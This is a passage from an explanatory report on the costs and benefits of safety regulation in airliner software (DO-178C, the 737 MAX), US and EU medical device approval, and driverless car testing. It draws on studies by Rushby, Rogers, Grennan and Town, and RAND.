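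The firm had tried to predict the effort with COCOMO II, a standard formula that uses a program's expected size and 22 ratings of the project. The formula gave 1,257 person-months, but the project took 1,780, or 42% more. It also took 54 months instead of 30.6. Part of the gap arose because the managers had expected only 140,000 lines of code. With the correct size, the formula would have given about 1,560 person-months. The remaining overrun of about 14% might come from DO-178C work that the formula doesn't count, or just from error in the estimate.

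The prediction already included some of the cost of assurance, because the firm's ratings for reliability and documentation raised the prediction by 55%. If the whole 14% was also due to assurance, the total increase would be about 77%. This figure is rough because managers chose the ratings by judgement, but it is much smaller than the gap between levels A and D in the Eurocontrol figures.

Vendors of certification services give lower numbers still. One vendor estimated in 2014 that DO-178B raised costs by 20–40%, and that DO-178C can add to this. An industry rule of thumb is that level C takes about 30% more money and time than level D, while the Eurocontrol figures imply at least 60%. These vendors have an interest in making certification look affordable, and neither the 2014 estimate nor the rule of thumb comes with enough data to check it.

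Careful work can also save money. The software for Lockheed's C-130J transport reportedly had a tenth of the usual number of errors in FAA testing and cost half as much as ordinary non-critical software, after its developers put more effort into the early stages. But this is a single project that its supporters chose to publicise, so we can't infer from it what happens on average.

Even the high estimates are affordable for an airliner, because the manufacturer pays once and sells many aircraft. At $1,000 per eight-hour working day, the Brazilian project would have cost about $34 million. Spread over 500 aircraft, that is $68,000 each, a small fraction of an airliner's price.

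### The accident record

When Rushby revised his paper in about 2012, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying much safer. Accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground used to cause half of all aviation deaths, but a warning system that depends on software had largely eliminated them.

The record is worse if we include failures that did not cause a crash. In 2008, for example, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down sharply off Western Australia after its flight-control software mishandled false angle-of-attack data, injuring more than 100 people. From events like this, Rushby guessed that recent aircraft software failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. That is at least 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition, though most of these failures were far from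 catastrophic.

It is hard to say how much of the good record is due to DO-178C, because practically every manufacturer of airliners follows it and there is no comparison group. Other factors might also explain the record. Few companies make these systems, and most of them have long experience. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly. Investigators study every accident and publish what they learn. Manufacturers also test the complete aircraft heavily, though DO-178C doesn't count those tests as evidence for the software. Rushby worried that outsourcing was weakening some of these protections by moving work to firms without a tradition of safety.

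The best evidence for DO-178C is Rushby's statement that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. Programming errors are common in ordinary software, so something in the aviation industry's practice must be catching them. The Level A coding and testing objectives are a plausible explanation, although whole-aircraft testing may also contribute.

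If nearly all failures come from errors in requirements, extra money would probably do more good there than in further checks on code. Dropping the existing checks might not be safe, though, because they may be the only reason programming errors are rare. Rushby suggests automating more of the expensive code checking and using better tools to analyse requirements.

Requirements are the weak point because of how DO-178C argues for safety. The standard is supposed to show that software performs its intended function with an acceptable level of safety. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, its argument has two main steps: the software requirements properly reflect the system requirements, and the program satisfies the software requirements. These steps show correctness, which establishes safety only if the system requirements already include everything that safety needs. A separate process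 has to ensure that they do, because a developer who follows DO-178C will implement bad requirements as written.

The same separate process assigns the software level. If it wrongly assigns level D to a program that could bring down an aircraft, the developer will comply fully while doing much less checking than the risk calls for. Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C often gives no reason why a set of objectives should be enough. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but there was little agreement about why. So the guidelines record a great deal of experience, but nobody can use them to calculate how much safety would be lost by dropping a particular objective.

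### The Boeing 737 MAX

Holloway and Graydon published their report in January 2018. That October a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements allowed it to act on one sensor, although the aircraft had two, and to act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation, from 0.6 to about 2.5 degrees.

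The underlying mistake was in the hazard assessment. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off several other warnings, which the crews had to make sense of all at once.

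Stricter assurance of the code would not have helped. Engineers could have traced every line of MCAS to a requirement, had independent colleagues review it and achieved full MC/DC, and the tests would still have confirmed that a high reading from one sensor pushed the nose down, as Boeing intended. The rule against single failures would have helped if Boeing had applied it to this hazard. But that rule only covers failures classified as catastrophic, and an over-optimistic assumption about pilots kept this hazard out of that category.

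Whether the accidents count against the clean record of airliner software depends on what we mean by a software error. A defender of DO-178C can fairly say that the code was correct and the failure happened elsewhere. But passengers need the whole process to work, and a good record for code is a poor guide to the risk from a new function whose hazards the manufacturer has misunderstood. The FAA had also left much of the detailed review to Boeing's own employees, so the independent check that might have caught the mistake was weaker than it seemed.

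The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and activates only once for each high reading. The fix changed the requirements, and the need for it was fairly obvious once people asked the right question about the hazard.

### What the rules delay or keep out

Airliners with new features need special conditions, as small aircraft did. In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to Part 25, its airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes, to reduce the need for them. This should help most with technology that the FAA already understands, since it can write a general rule only if it knows what to require. Manufacturers would know the requirements earlier, and the FAA would not have to keep settling the same questions.

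DO-178C is harder to apply to machine learning because it works best when a person has written each line of code to satisfy a requirement. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, which may set millions of numbers, and no engineer can say which requirement a particular number serves. MC/DC is almost useless here because the code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a few tests may cover every decision in it while showing very little about what the network will do.

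SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint committee with EUROCAE in 2019 to deal with this. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) described what a new standard would need. The committee has since been writing that standard, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave a publication target of June 2026, though EUROCAE had listed 31 December 2026 on the committee's page. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development, about seven years after the committee was set up.

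Regulators are at a similar stage. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them, and a second proposal will adapt these standards to particular parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September.

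More autonomous systems are further away. In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a concept paper that covers them for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The paper also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It is technical guidance for future rules, and a manufacturer seeking approval for such a system now would have to work out much of the method with the authority.

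Some developers avoid the problem by leaving the decision to the pilot. Ryan describes a system from the company Kairós that organises information and compares options for the crew, who still make every choice. The system was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. This design may well be sensible, but it restricts what the system can do. Its safety also depends on pilots noticing bad advice, and a similar kind of assumption failed on the 737 MAX.

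Another approach is to add a simple conventional program that monitors the complicated one and signals other systems to ignore its output if it breaks a safety rule. Rushby shows that the combined rate of dangerous failures is at most the complicated system's rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor has a flaw. If the complicated system does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the combined rate is at most about one in 10 million per hour. This works only if engineers can write down what counts as dangerous and the aircraft can manage without the function when the monitor shuts it off. It suits an automatic taxiing system, which can stop, better than a system that has to land the aircraft.

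An airline cannot legally connect an uncertified system to an aircraft's flight controls, so there is little displacement here. Until machine learning is approved, airlines rely on conventional software and trained pilots. This combination is already very safe, so a delay of a few years probably causes few deaths. The ground-warning system is a reason for some caution, because it addressed a cause of half of all aviation deaths, and a long delay in approving it would have led to many additional deaths. Nobody has yet shown that a machine-learned system could prevent a comparable share of the remaining deaths.

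## Medical devices: what changes when approval becomes lighter or stricter

Unlike airliner software, medical devices have comparison groups. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes moves one type of device to a lighter class of regulation while similar types stay in the same class. For years, companies could also sell heart implants in Europe with much less evidence than they needed in the United States.

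Neither system requires a worst-case guarantee. American law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and clinical trials mostly measure how patients do on average. A worst-case requirement would probably cost more than the figures below suggest.

### The American routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, only have to register and follow general rules.

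A Class II device usually needs 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker can usually do this without a clinical trial, which keeps the cost down, but a device that closely resembles a flawed one may also be cleared.

A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to supply evidence about the device itself, normally from clinical trials. Markedly new devices start in Class III because the FDA does not yet know their risks. Since 1997, a maker who thinks a new device is too low-risk for Class III has been able to request Class I or II through a route called De Novo.

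The shares of device categories below come from Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*. The costs come from a 2010 survey by Makower, Meer and Denend, which Rogers cites.

| Class | Usual route | Share of device categories | Average cost of FDA requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Registration | 41% | No estimate |
| II (moderate risk) | 510(k) clearance | 56% | $24 million and a ten-month delay |
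| III (high risk) | Premarket approval | about 2% | $75 million |

These costs are rough, since the 204 firms surveyed were mostly at an early stage and reported their own totals. A large company that has filed many 510(k)s probably pays much less for the next one. The $75 million is about four-fifths of the total cost of taking a Class III device from concept to approval, and much of it pays for clinical trials, some of which a responsible company would have run anyway.

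Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than those that followed, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. The data cover more than three decades of approvals, according to an earlier version in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014). By a rough calculation, the delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

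Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so the pioneer's delay doesn't seem to come from the FDA needing extra time to understand an unfamiliar technology. Approval times fell once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that part of the delay comes from not knowing what the application should contain. Later applicants benefit from what the FDA and the pioneer worked out together without sharing the burden.

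This discourages firms that cannot afford to wait. Stern found that financially constrained firms made up a 25–52% smaller share of pioneers than of followers, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*. Some of that gap might exist without the FDA, since small firms also find it harder to pay for early research.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

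Rogers tracked patents, FDA submissions, insurance claims and injury reports before and after the FDA moved device types to a less strictly regulated class. The FDA moved 12 types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Most moves from Class II to Class I came in two batches, in 1996 and 1998.

The method, a stacked difference-in-differences, compares each reclassified type with similar types that the FDA had not reclassified. If patents rose from 8 to 25 a year for a reclassified type and from 8 to 13 for its comparison types, the estimated effect would be 17 minus 5, or 12 patents a year. Rogers combined these comparisons in one calculation, allowing for different starting levels and yearly changes in each. This avoids comparing a newly reclassified type with one still responding to its own reclassification, which can distort the result.

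Rogers built three comparison groups, because any one of them could be misleading:

- types with similar numbers of patents, new firms or injury reports in the five years before the change, which Rogers prefers;
- types that treat similar conditions, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when the FDA moved daily-wear lenses to Class II;
- types that the FDA reclassified only after the period of the study, which it presumably considered borderline earlier on.

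The timing of the changes also suggests that the FDA wasn't acting because a technology was about to take off. If it had been, patents would probably have started rising faster than in the comparison groups before the announcement, and Rogers found no sign of that. For daily-wear lenses, the FDA took about ten years to announce the move, largely because the key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

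Compared with the preferred comparison group, moving device types from Class III to Class II raised patents by about 140%, from a starting level of eight a year per device type, and submissions of new devices to the FDA by about 315%, from one a year to four. Later patents also received more citations. The number of companies making their first FDA submission rose by 600%, from one every 14 years to roughly one every two years. Submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA review, and by about 50% among those with the most.

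Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually. Some of the early submissions were probably products that companies had already developed, or were already selling in Europe, but had not thought worth the cost of premarket approval. The patent figures are less precise because Rogers matched patents to devices by keywords. When Rogers used a language model to remove patents that did not describe a device, the increase was about a third smaller in number but larger as a percentage of the new starting level.

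Moving devices from Class II to Class I had less effect on innovation. Patents rose by about 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant against the preferred comparison group. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%.

However, prices probably fell, though the amount is uncertain. Rogers reports that outpatient procedures using the deregulated devices became 32% cheaper, but that figure is a fall of 0.32 in the logarithm of the price, which is equivalent to about 27%. Rogers used a language model to decide which procedures depended on which devices. When human medical coders did the matching, the fall was only about 13%. The larger estimate covers 15 device types and has only two years of prices from before deregulation. Prices hardly changed after devices moved from Class III to Class II.

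### Whether the lighter rules made devices less safe

For moves from Class III to Class II, the detailed results are less reassuring than Rogers's summary, which reports no increase in severe adverse events. Before the change, the FDA received one report of a hospitalisation every four years for the average device type. Afterwards, it received about three more a year than expected from the preferred comparison group, a statistically significant increase. The estimates from the other two comparison groups were about the same size but too uncertain to rule out chance.

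Companies were launching four times as many devices, so more patients were probably using them, which could explain the rise in reports even if each device was no more dangerous than before. Checking this would require dividing the injuries by the number of uses, but Rogers could link only three of these 12 device types to procedures in the insurance data, too few for the calculation. So we don't know whether the risk to each patient rose or fell.

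Rogers found that when devices moved from Class II to Class I and the FDA stopped reviewing them, hospitalisations fell by 61–71% compared with what would otherwise have happened. Deaths may have fallen by 40–70%. This improvement in safety is surprising, and Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, raised a serious objection to an earlier version of the study.

Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* points out that the FDA's injury database gained new sources of reports during the period. It added hospitals and other users in 1991, distributors and volunteers in 1993, and manufacturers in 1996, when many of the moves to Class I took place. Few reports existed before then, so similar trends in the early years are weak evidence that the two groups were alike.

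The later version still has the problem. The average deregulated device type had 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year before the change, but the estimated effect is a fall of 1.77 a year, which is more than the number reported to begin with. Reporting rose for both groups after 1996, and the estimate means that it rose less for the deregulated types. The estimated fall in life-threatening events also varies from 0.14 to 7.08 a year, depending on the comparison group.

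Rogers's 2025 version answers part of this objection:

- Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison group, and the 1996 change did not affect those sources.
- The result held when Rogers divided injuries by the number of procedures, for the 15 device types where this was possible.
- Recalls, which come from separate records, ended up about 50% lower for deregulated types. But the recall data begin only in 2000, and the gap appears about seven years after the change.

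These checks make it less likely that the whole effect comes from the database. Doubt remains about the years before 1996, because the checks can't make up for injury reports that the database never contained. It seems fairly safe to conclude that deregulation did not make these devices much more dangerous, but the claim that it made them 60% safer is less certain.

Fiedler also doubted that the results would apply to other devices, because the types that the FDA moved out of Class III looked very different from those that stayed. Rogers accepts this and describes the results as applying only to lower-risk types within each class. For the moves to Class I, Fiedler asked why the FDA had treated these types differently from supposedly similar ones. Rogers's best answer is the comparison with types that the FDA moved to Class I in 2019 under the same criteria. Hospitalisations fell in that comparison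 too, although the result was only marginally significant.

### Liability and maturity as substitutes for review

Rogers explains the apparent improvement in safety partly by the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, many makers of Class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing to their FDA clearance, while makers of Class I devices could not. Moving a device to Class I therefore removed the review but exposed its maker to larger damages. Moving a device from Class III to Class II left the defence in place, which would explain why safety did not improve after those changes.

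If this is right, large companies should respond more than small ones, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. Rogers found this pattern. The largest firms became more than 150% more likely to patent a safety feature, while the increase was smaller among other firms. Serious injuries from small firms' devices fell less than those from large firms' devices, and the share of lawsuits against small firms that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply.

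The FDA provided another test in 2015 when it moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. Most of their makers had already lost the defence, so the move did not change their exposure to lawsuits. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, deaths or recalls, as the liability explanation predicts.

However, the Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996, the same year as the first batch of moves to Class I. Device types that stayed in Class II may therefore have lost much of their protection at about the same time, making the difference in liability too small to support the explanation.

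The 2015 result may be more useful for policy than the earlier ones, whatever role lawsuits play. By then, manufacturers had been reporting injuries to the database for almost 20 years, so a large increase in injuries would have been easier to see. After the FDA stopped requiring 510(k) clearance for these device types, the number of new companies filing patents nearly doubled within two years, and there was no measurable harm. For devices like these, the review seems to have held back a good deal of innovation and added little safety.

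Rogers's other explanation is that review matters less once engineers know how a type of device fails. For each type, Rogers compared the change in the share of injury reports that were serious with the number of years since the type first appeared, and found that older types did better. The fitted lines suggest that moving a type from Class III to Class II stops raising this share once the type is about 30 years old, and that moving one from Class II to Class I stops raising it at 63 years. More than 80% of Class III types are already over 30 years old.

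These ages are too uncertain to use as rules. The Class III line is based on few device types, and its slope was only marginally significant when safety was measured another way. The Class II slope on that second measure could easily be due to chance. But the general idea is sensible, because testing before sale gives more information about a device whose failures nobody has yet seen than about one that doctors have used for decades.

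Rogers suggests that the FDA could relax its review earlier if small makers had to carry liability insurance. The insurer would have a reason to check the device and charge more for a dangerous one. This would deal with the bankruptcy problem, but the proposal depends on insurers being able to judge the risk of a new device, which may be no easier for them than for the FDA.

### How much testing is worth waiting for

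Rogers studied established devices, and the case for testing is much stronger for new ones. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the American and European markets from 2004 to 2013 for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. In the United States, makers had to show that a stent was safe and effective. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certified only that it was safe and performed as the maker intended, which required much smaller trials.

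European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 in the United States, and stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But European doctors knew less about the stents they were implanting. Companies had published a clinical trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents and only 20% of those sold only in Europe. The trials averaged 1,313 patients for FDA-approved stents and 280 for the others. By the rule of three, a complication that never appeared in a trial could still affect up to about one in 440 patients if the trial had 1,313 patients, and up to about one in 93 if it had 280.

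Grennan and Town tested whether doctors valued the extra evidence by comparing stents already on sale in Europe that were going through American trials with those that were not. The quality of both groups was similarly uncertain at first. As the trials went on, European doctors' use of the stents being tested increased and became steadier. Their use of the other stents showed neither change, so doctors seem to have learned very little from ordinary use.

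They then built a model of which stents doctors chose and which ones companies would bring to market under different rules. With no testing, only 12.5% of the patients in the model would have received a stent, compared with 24% under European rules, because doctors would have been too unsure of the devices. Testing therefore made this market larger, even though it delayed each product.

In the model, the best policy required trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe's and would have raised the total benefit to patients and companies by 4–6%, after subtracting the cost of the trials and the harm from the delay. The American delay was about ten months for all stents and 17 months for those that release a drug, and the latter is close to the best length. Europe could avoid part of the cost by relying on American trials. If the United States had stopped requiring the extra evidence, the total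 benefit in Europe would have fallen by 6.4%.

The right amount of testing depends heavily on how much new products differ in quality. If stents had differed half as much, at most about one extra month of trials would have been worthwhile, while twice the difference would have made 18 or 19 extra months best, with a gain of 10–13%. The right amount also depends on the cost of trials, which Grennan and Town assumed to be $1.6 million a month. At five times that amount, extra trials added nothing to the total benefit if companies dropped products that could not recover the cost.

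Regulators could also allow products on sale earlier and study them afterwards. If doctors could learn as much from later use as from a trial, at no extra cost, the total benefit would rise by an estimated 15–18%. Europe at the time was far from this extreme case because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which results. Still, the estimate suggests that good records after sale could replace some testing beforehand.

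The study measures the value of knowing how well stents work, since both systems already required evidence of safety. It therefore supports the American trials for stents in those years, but it doesn't show how strict a requirement for safety alone should be. It also infers that value from doctors' choices, which may not always be best for patients.

### Europe's stricter rules

The European Union tightened its rules with the Medical Device Regulation, which was adopted in 2017 and took effect in 2021. It demands stronger clinical evidence, moves many existing products into higher-risk categories and requires makers to keep collecting data after sale. Products certified under the old rules need new certificates, and fewer notified bodies can issue them.

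This created a queue. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) gives a median of 19–22 months from application to certificate. The figure comes from the industry, which has an interest in showing that the process is slow. But Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service reports that an official evaluation also found bottlenecks, unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices.

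Some manufacturers withdrew older, low-margin products because a new certificate would have cost more than it was worth. Nobody has a reliable count of these products. The European database that could provide one became mandatory only in May 2026, nine years after the EU adopted the regulation. Surveys of manufacturers also show companies moving their first launches away from Europe, reversing the pattern in the stent market.

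*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* found that lack of knowledge could keep makers of medical software, especially start-ups, out of the market. This fits Rogers's finding that the least experienced firms respond most when the rules become lighter.

The EU has extended the deadlines for older products several times because the notified bodies lacked capacity, as A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* explains. The riskiest products now have until the end of 2027, and most others until the end of 2028, if their makers applied and signed a contract with a notified body in 2024. The extensions prevented shortages but weakened the regulation, because a product certified under the old, weaker rules can stay on sale for years while a new and possibly safer competitor has to meet the stricter rules first.

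It is unclear whether the stricter rules have made devices safer, because Azamatov and colleagues found that the evidence was weakest on how the rules affected patients and health systems. They also found that sales of implants and laboratory tests, which need the most evidence, were growing by 4–8% a year, while sales of digital health and wearable products, which often face lighter rules or none, were growing by 15–20%. This could be displacement toward less regulated products, but newer and smaller markets usually grow faster. Home-built insulin systems and unapproved health software are clearer examples of displacement.

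The EU is trying to speed up the process. A regulation that applies from February 2027 limits each stage of an assessment: 30 days to review the application and sign a contract, 120 to audit the maker's quality system, 90 to assess the technical documents and 20 to make the decision. The total is 260 days, less than half the current median, although the notified body can interrupt each stage a limited number of times. From 2028, notified bodies will also have to publish their median times and costs every year. But the limits don't add assessors, so they may just move the queue to the period before an application starts.

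The European Commission also proposed broader changes in December 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules* (2025), these would simplify clinical evidence requirements and reduce the role of notified bodies. Breakthrough devices and those for rare conditions would get priority. The Commission expects savings of €3.3 billion a year (EU Reporter, *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules*, 2025), but it did not do a full impact assessment.

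Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on simplifying the rules for medical devices. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that a vote in the Parliament was due in December. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warns that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but there is so little evidence about what the checks achieve that the warning is hard to dismiss.

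### Safety cases for infusion pumps and planned updates for AI

The FDA has also changed what it asks for in two areas where its usual approval routes work poorly. One is infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids to a patient at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with them, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Some of the faults were in software. For example, a pump might register one key press as two, turning a dose of 5 into 55.

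These pumps generally reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which relies on comparison with an older device. That comparison is not much use if the older pump has the same fault, so the FDA proposed in 2010, and confirmed in final guidance in 2014, that makers should include a safety case in their 510(k) submissions. In a safety case, the maker might claim that the pump delivers the intended dose in a hospital, then list the ways it could fail to do so. For the repeated key press, the maker would explain how the design prevents the error or makes the nurse confirm the dose, and would cite tests of these safeguards.

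Asking for an argument about each new infusion pump's own hazards supplements a review process that otherwise relies on resemblance to earlier devices, at some extra cost. Because the request covered new infusion pumps generally, its effect on injuries is hard to separate from the effects of the recalls and redesigns in the same years.

The other change is for AI-enabled devices, whose makers may want to update them often. A significant change to a device with 510(k) clearance normally needs a new submission. If each submission took close to the ten months in the 2010 survey, a maker could have a better version ready long before hospitals could use it. Meanwhile, patients would still depend on the older version, which might miss more disease.

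A US law of December 2022 lets the FDA approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. The plan might let the maker retrain it on scans from more hospitals and release the new version without another submission, provided that the new version detects at least as many bleeds as the old one on a separate set of scans and raises no more false alarms. A change the plan does not cover, such as looking for tumours as well, still needs a new review.

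The plan gives the FDA control over the limits and the test while removing most of the delay. The test is the weak point, because an update could pass and still do worse for some patients if the test scans don't resemble those of the hospitals that use the program. No reviewer would look at the update before release. Makers also have to predict which changes they will want, which is difficult in such a fast-moving field.

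The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025. By then it had authorised about 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them without a plan. The record from 2025 and 2026 is therefore too short to show whether updates under these plans are as safe as those the FDA reviews one by one.

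## Driverless cars: proof of safety, cautious driving and the cost of waiting

While an airline waits for a new flight computer, it can keep using an old one that is already very safe. Delaying driverless cars leaves people driving themselves, and crashes kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone. Requiring near-perfect evidence that the cars are safe could therefore easily cause more deaths than it prevents. The outcome depends on how safe the cars are, which is hard to find out before many of them are on the road.

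### Who has to be convinced

In the United States, a manufacturer can sell a driverless car without federal approval. It certifies for itself that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall later. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not whether the software makes sensible decisions in traffic. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and most of the evidence on their safety comes from these reports.

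States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company needs a further permit to carry paying passengers. Arizona mostly accepts a company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless services, but also relies heavily on what the company certifies.

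The European Union requires type approval, so a national authority has to approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 applied this to fully automated vehicles, at first for no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The manufacturer submits a hazard analysis and evidence of how it manages safety. Inspectors audit these, then test the vehicle on tracks and roads. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour, so in practice the authority has to judge the manufacturer's argument.

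Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but it sets no numerical target. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives itself, and a person at the wheel is then immune from prosecution for most driving offences. Much of the Act still depends on detailed rules, which the government planned to finish in the second half of 2027. It planned for pilot services to start in spring 2026.

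Companies can organise their evidence with UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards that the safety case must either address or justify leaving out. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements after release that would reveal false assumptions. But UL 4600 sets no acceptable crash rate, so two companies could both follow it while accepting quite different risks. No federal law requires companies to follow it.

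None of these authorities requires a worst-case guarantee. Only the European Union suggests a number, and that number is an average.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

The obvious way to show that a car is safe is to drive it a long way. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

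Even this is optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Other tests allow for some deaths but take much longer:

| What the test should show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
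| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For deaths, the same hundred cars would have to drive for about 500 years to complete that test.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these use the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This isn't a serious problem for most of the table. The 275 million figure doesn't use the Gaussian, and a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 99 deaths in 11 billion miles, enough for the approximation to work well. The objection matters more for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers, but exact probabilities still show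 that a large improvement is far easier to prove than a small one. After 580 million miles, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile would have about an 87% chance of proving that it was safer.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot programmes, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

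### Releasing cars early or waiting until they are nearly perfect

Kalra then worked with David Groves on the cost of waiting. Their report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compares a policy of allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting for a much larger improvement. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they modelled:

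| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with the average driver | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Driverless cars reach 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting therefore gains 15 years of safer new cars but loses 20 years of sales, which results in about 520,000 more deaths. According to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the futures that Kalra and Groves tried in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

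These results depend on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves expected improvement to come mainly from driving in varied conditions, so a ban on sales would also slow the progress that regulators were waiting for. If developers could learn nearly as much from simulation and small trial fleets, the wait would be shorter than 20 years and do much less harm.

The early-release policy also requires a way to tell when a car is 10% safer than a human driver. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that proving a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator therefore could not enforce this threshold by road testing, and would have to either trust other evidence or approve cars that might be less safe than human drivers. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

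Another objection is that a bad crash could turn the public against the technology. Kalra thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes for this reason. Suppose early release risked a backlash so severe that driverless cars saved nobody by 2070, while waiting carried no such risk. By rough arithmetic from the figures above, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of that backlash was more than 47%. If a backlash only delayed the cars until 2040, early release would never do much worse than waiting.

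People may not judge the two kinds of death equally, though. Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher, told HealthDay (2017) that the decision would depend on people's tolerance for machine error and human error as well as on the statistics. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* reports a complaint from Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept what human drivers do.

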